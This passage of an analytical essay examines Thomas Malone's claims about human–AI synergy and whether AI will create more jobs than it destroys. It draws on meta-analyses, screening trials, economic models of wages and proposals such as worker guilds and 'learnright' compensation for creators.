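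The idea that feedback helps is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The estimate of 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the original experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that feedback helps less when it is noisy or late, and feedback in a lot of real work is both.

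*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on working with AI, offers a less hopeful explanation. It takes an experiment by Green and Chen as proof that people cannot judge when an AI's advice is wrong, and concludes that the person adds "noise" to the decision. That fits the hotel reviews, but "cannot" is too strong, because people with the same interface evidently did judge the AI's advice about the birds well.

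The largest newer study, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI only, with almost entirely different papers. As of October 26, 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Augmentation averaged 0.53 and synergy −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so we can't say that synergy has become worse. But on average it clearly hasn't appeared so far, though in 2024 Malone had named generative AI as one reason not to give up on collaboration.

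Two details are more encouraging for Malone. Pairs that divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, showed more synergy than those that didn't, as he and his co-authors had suspected from four effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the link as a hypothesis, since studies with divided work may also differ in other ways. The second detail is that the synergy figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most researchers still don't measure what the AI can do alone. But for the same reason, most published success stories about working with AI don't show whether the person was needed.

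The way the team produced the study is also evidence on this question. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, "all with minimal human involvement", while the three researchers designed the process and checked samples of 30 papers at each step. A second AI from a different company also checked samples. By Malone's definition, this arrangement is much closer to humans in the loop than to computers in the group. The researchers describe their own checks as small and warn that the agents may have made errors.

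### Three cases from 2026

Combining people and computers looks better in studies of real work than in the laboratory, though partly because the comparisons are easier. The strongest case is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to screening by radiologists using AI or to the standard procedure, which uses two radiologists and no AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent under the standard procedure. False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown 44 percent less reading work. Cancers that turned up between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

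This is excellent evidence of augmentation in a setting where mistakes matter. It compares people who had AI with people who didn't, so it can't show whether the AI would have done as well by itself. That may not matter much to a hospital that isn't allowed, or doesn't want, to leave the decision to a machine. As Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say, augmentation is a sensible measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

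The evidence from programming is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review that code, and that the AI's share was 25 percent in October 2024. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is evidence against the view that people have become superfluous in programming, because few companies have better AI or more reason to use it. But the share of changes involving people can fall quickly, and it doesn't show whether the code was better than what people or AI would have written alone.

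The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, comes closest to what Malone originally hoped for. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026 after working with the company's AI, Claude. In Alpöge's account, the mathematician guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody had proved the hypothesis without AI in 167 years, so the pair did better than people alone.

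Again, there is no comparison with the AI alone. Anthropic had reported that summer that Claude tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis but found another new result along the way. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check that result, and Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, did so. The earlier failure isn't a controlled test of what Claude could have done in November without Alpöge. His guidance may have been essential, or it may have saved a few weeks, and we can't tell which from one successful proof.

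## Whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates

A person can keep a job without improving on what an AI could do alone if the person costs less or customers prefer dealing with people, so the disappointing results on human–AI synergy aren't enough to predict what will happen to employment. Malone expects AI to eliminate many jobs, including skilled office jobs, but thinks it will probably create more than it eliminates. He also thinks people who lose their jobs will need help.

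Malone's position has changed little since 2018, though the tone varies. "We should probably relax about this," he told Baskin that May, arguing that jobs would disappear more slowly than many people expected and that new ones would probably outnumber them. The tone is less reassuring in the description of a January 2019 podcast, MIT Technology Review's *How AI Is Changing Knowledge Work*, where he predicts that AI, robotics and automation will destroy many jobs, including those of highly skilled knowledge workers, while creating others.

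In the summary of their 2020 brief, Malone and colleagues say that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, "like all previous labor-saving technologies". They are more careful in the body, where they call it reasonable to assume that new jobs will appear as old ones go, "unless there is a sharp break with the past", which is what the pessimists expect. After ChatGPT's release, Malone agreed on the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast that generative AI would change white-collar work, but said "we worry too much". He thought most people who lost their jobs would find more interesting ones, though he called this an optimistic view and said it wouldn't be true for everyone.

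### Farmers, website designers and plumbers

Malone's main evidence is the history of farming. In 1800, according to Malone and colleagues, 90 percent of Americans worked in agriculture. By 1900 machines such as the mechanized reaper had helped cut the share to 40 percent, and by 2000 it was below 2 percent. This did not cause lasting mass unemployment, because manufacturing and services grew. Workers could leave farming because rising productivity let a few farmers feed everyone else. Output per farm worker rose nearly fifteenfold in the second half of the twentieth century alone.

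The brief's explanation for all the new jobs is that people keep wanting new things, which the economist David Autor calls the insatiability of human demand. Those jobs are hard to picture in advance. On the podcast Malone talked about his grandfather, who moved in the 1930s to the New Mexico farm where Malone later grew up. If someone had told him that his grandchildren's friends would be website designers, software developers and social media influencers, he would have asked what that even meant. He certainly wouldn't have believed that such jobs would replace those of the shoemakers, plumbers and farmers he knew. (Plumber is an odd choice, since plumbing is Malone's favorite example of work that machines can't do.)

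The story explains why people may worry too much, since they can see the jobs at risk but not the ones that might be created. It doesn't show that new jobs will be created.

Malone gives a more substantial reason when he lists what people still do better. According to the brief, human work is likely to become more valuable where it takes social skills, such as comforting a cancer patient, or physical skill in unpredictable places. The same goes for work that takes common sense, or the general intelligence to handle something new, such as flames from a forest fire across the freeway. Automation can also push a job toward these strengths. When banks introduced cash machines, they kept about as many tellers as before, but the tellers became more like salespeople. Common sense now looks like a less secure advantage than physical skill or human company. The brief's example is knowing that a caller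 from out of town probably doesn't want a local restaurant table in five minutes, and a current chatbot would have little trouble with that.

Malone and his co-authors caution that during the Industrial Revolution in Britain, it took several generations for working people's real wages to grow. "In the long run" can therefore mean longer than a working life, which is too late to help workers who are laid off.

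How fast jobs disappear also matters. On the brief's figures, farming's share of American employment shrank by about 0.8 percent a year in the nineteenth century and about 3 percent a year in the twentieth. Even at the faster rate, the share took about 23 years to halve, so much of the change could happen as old farmers retired and their children found other work. But if AI halved the number of customer service agents in five years, most of them would have to change occupation mid-career.

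### If machines can do the new jobs too

The farm comparison depends on the fact that a tractor could replace a farmhand but couldn't also do his next job at the factory. According to Quartz (2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the mechanism in a 2019 paper. Automation takes tasks away from workers, which reduces the demand for labor. New tasks restore that demand, provided people have a comparative advantage in them.

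People can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. Suppose an AI can write ten reports or settle five complaints in an hour, while a person can write one report or settle one complaint. Settling a complaint takes the AI as long as writing two reports, but takes the person only as long as writing one. If the AI's time is scarce, the company should use the AI to write reports and pay the person to settle complaints.

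But an AI's time may not stay scarce. A company that can cheaply rent another copy doesn't need to ration it. An hour of the person's work is then worth a fifth of an hour of the AI's, and the company won't pay more than that unless its customers want a human to do the work. The person still has a comparative advantage, but may not earn enough from it to live on.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) extends this reasoning by assuming that AI can do all economically valuable work, including any new jobs, and that computing power keeps growing. In his model, the economy eventually automates all the work essential to growth, which he calls bottleneck work. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labor's share of GDP falls toward zero. If replacing every worker would take H units of computing power and the economy has C units, labor's share is roughly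 H/(H + C), which shrinks as C grows. When C is 99 times H, workers together receive about 1 percent of income.

People might still have jobs, because some work is not essential to growth. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" for that reason. Malone could be right that there will be plenty of jobs, even if nearly all the gains go to whoever owns the computers. Workers with a tiny share of an enormous economy would not necessarily be poor, but the number of jobs doesn't measure how well off they are.

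Wages could also fall long before AI outperforms people. In a model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), even a fairly weak general AI, which human specialists still outperform, increases output and lowers the price of that output. Specialists' wages fall 30 percent (from 4.15 to 2.90 in the model's units) and coordinators' wages fall 46 percent, with no loss of employment. When the AI gets much better, a firm in the model gradually cuts its specialists to zero. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show that wages can fall even with full employment.

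None of these economists is replying to Malone, but he considered the extreme case in his 2019 interview with Guszcza and Schwartz. Even if machines could do everything better and more cheaply, he said, we would still want people for some things, such as keeping us company. We go to see live actors although television offers a higher-quality performance, and he doubted that machines playing football against each other would be as entertaining. He is probably right, but a few dozen players can entertain tens of thousands of spectators, so this kind of work would employ relatively few people. Keeping people company is a more promising source of jobs, because one person can't do it for thousands of others at once.

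The economist Anton Korinek gives a reason to be wary of the historical record in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*. For most of history, land was the scarce resource and people were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution reversed this, and AI could reverse it again. If so, the two centuries Malone relies on were an unusually good time to be a worker. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* defends the comparison with farming but accepts that AI might not follow the same path.

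Acemoglu and Restrepo also raise a problem that doesn't depend on very capable AI. They use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that replaces workers without raising productivity much. The 2020 brief gives the examples of self-checkout in shops and automated telephone menus, which often just pass the work on to the customer. Malone and his co-authors use the idea to advise companies against treating AI mainly as a way to cut costs. But the idea also weakens their forecast, because the farm story needed a huge rise in productivity. A company can profit from replacing its call center with a mediocre chatbot, while the economy may gain very little to pay for new jobs.

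Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur turned author, thinks automation could reduce consumer demand. He called *Superminds* "a fascinating deep dive" in an endorsement reprinted by World of Books, but the 2020 brief tries to allay fears raised by books including his own *Rise of the Robots* (2015). In *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?*, an interview with Worrall (2015), Ford said that office workers who repeatedly produce the same kinds of reports were among the most threatened. He said that writing software to replace a college graduate was much easier than building a robot to clean toilets, and that as people lost jobs or wages, they would buy less.

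This is a good answer to the claim that human wants are insatiable, because a want creates a job only if somebody can pay. It is less convincing as a forecast of permanent collapse. The money companies save on wages goes to lower prices or to owners, and governments can tax and redistribute it. Ford himself proposed a guaranteed income.

Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, reduces the jobs debate to how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. In 2020 Malone was reassuring on both questions, because he expected new jobs to appear and thought human-level AI was many decades away. His AI timeline now looks doubtful, so his argument about jobs has to depend much more on job creation.

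### The labor market since ChatGPT

The overall unemployment rate supports Malone's view so far. US unemployment was a little over 5 percent when Ford gave his 2015 interview, and it stayed below that in the years after ChatGPT's release. But a national average can hide problems in particular occupations.

It is uncertain how far AI is responsible for the contraction in white-collar employment that Quartz blames on it and describes as "without clear precedent". Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and its timing fits rising interest rates better. AI could still have deepened the decline. Companies' explanations don't settle the matter, because executives may blame AI for cuts that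 had other causes, or may not mention AI when they stop replacing people who leave.

It is even harder to count the jobs AI has created. Brookings points out that the research covers occupations that already exist, so it can miss entirely new ones. Growth in total employment wouldn't show that AI had created the jobs. Malone's claim that AI will create more jobs than it destroys is therefore very difficult to test, even in retrospect. Unemployment data can't distinguish his view from Restrepo's either, because Restrepo's model allows full employment even when computing costs hold down wages.

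One of Malone's examples of a new job, software developer, could weaken his argument. The publisher's description of the 2026 edition of Ford's *Rise of the Robots* lists software developers among the knowledge workers whom AI is poised to replace. That description is promotional, and the prediction may be wrong. But if it is right, new occupations are less safe than the farm story suggests, because AI can take them over within a generation.

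### Help for people who lose their jobs

Since 2018, Malone has recommended retraining, better matching of workers to jobs and, if necessary, financial support. In the brief, he and his colleagues make more specific recommendations, including more college places and online marketplaces that connect employers with workers. One of their examples is Bit Source, a company in eastern Kentucky that taught former coal miners to write software. In 2015, ten trainees earned $15 an hour during a 22-week course. They learned quickly, but the company took longer to win customers' trust.

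Programming was a sensible skill to learn in 2015, but it now illustrates the main risk of retraining, which is that AI may automate the new occupation too. The publisher's description of Ford's new edition goes further, saying that more training and education "aren't going to work". That is too sweeping, because a former programmer can still learn to be a nurse or an electrician. But the brief's example shows how hard it is to choose the right occupation.

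A more original proposal is the guild, an association that would provide insurance, pensions and training to people who move between employers. Members would pay in a percentage of their income in good times and receive a guaranteed minimum income in bad times, so the guild would have a financial incentive to retrain them and find them work. But insurance works best when misfortunes strike different people at different times. If AI cut the incomes of most translators in the same two years, a translators' guild would run out of money just when its members needed it. The brief also suggests guilds based on a shared school, employer or region, and some of these would spread the risk better.

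In May 2020 Malone proposed a "Digital WPA", named after the New Deal agency that hired unemployed Americans for public works. *Creating a Digital Work Projects Administration* (Lippel, Miura and colleagues, 2021), a plan he co-wrote, would have funded up to 4 million remote jobs for about $200 billion a year, or $50,000 a job. The plan was a response to the pandemic, but the 2020 brief suggests that government jobs could also help people displaced by AI. Scheduling vaccinations, tutoring online and redesigning government websites made sense when people had to stay at home, but AI can now do much of this work, so the jobs would need rethinking. The brief presents arguments for and against universal basic income without endorsing it.

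Malone's newest proposal, "learnright," is for creators whose work trains AI. He raised it at an MIT panel in March 2023, according to the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, and published an article on it that June. Eastwood explains in *How 'learnrights' would compensate creators for AI model training* that creators would register their work, and AI companies would negotiate a license with them or their agents. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright,'* add audits of training data, rewards for whistleblowers and penalties well above the license fee. They answer skeptics who think collective licensing would be too cumbersome by pointing out that ASCAP already collects royalties from radio stations and venues and passes them on to songwriters and publishers. The newsletter article *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs.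 Copyright Question?* notes that others had suggested similar rights, but credits Malone and his co-authors with a fully developed proposal.

Malone sounds much less relaxed about creative work than about jobs in general. He and Pasquale write that if AI can instantly imitate creative work, it is "hard to imagine many current markets for creative human expression surviving". Learnright would give creators some income from the machines that compete with them, and perhaps a reason to keep working. But supply and demand would set the fees, and an AI company with millions of works to choose from has little reason to pay much for any one of them. A famous novelist with a good agent might do well, but an illustrator just starting out, with few pictures to license and few clients, would probably still need another job.
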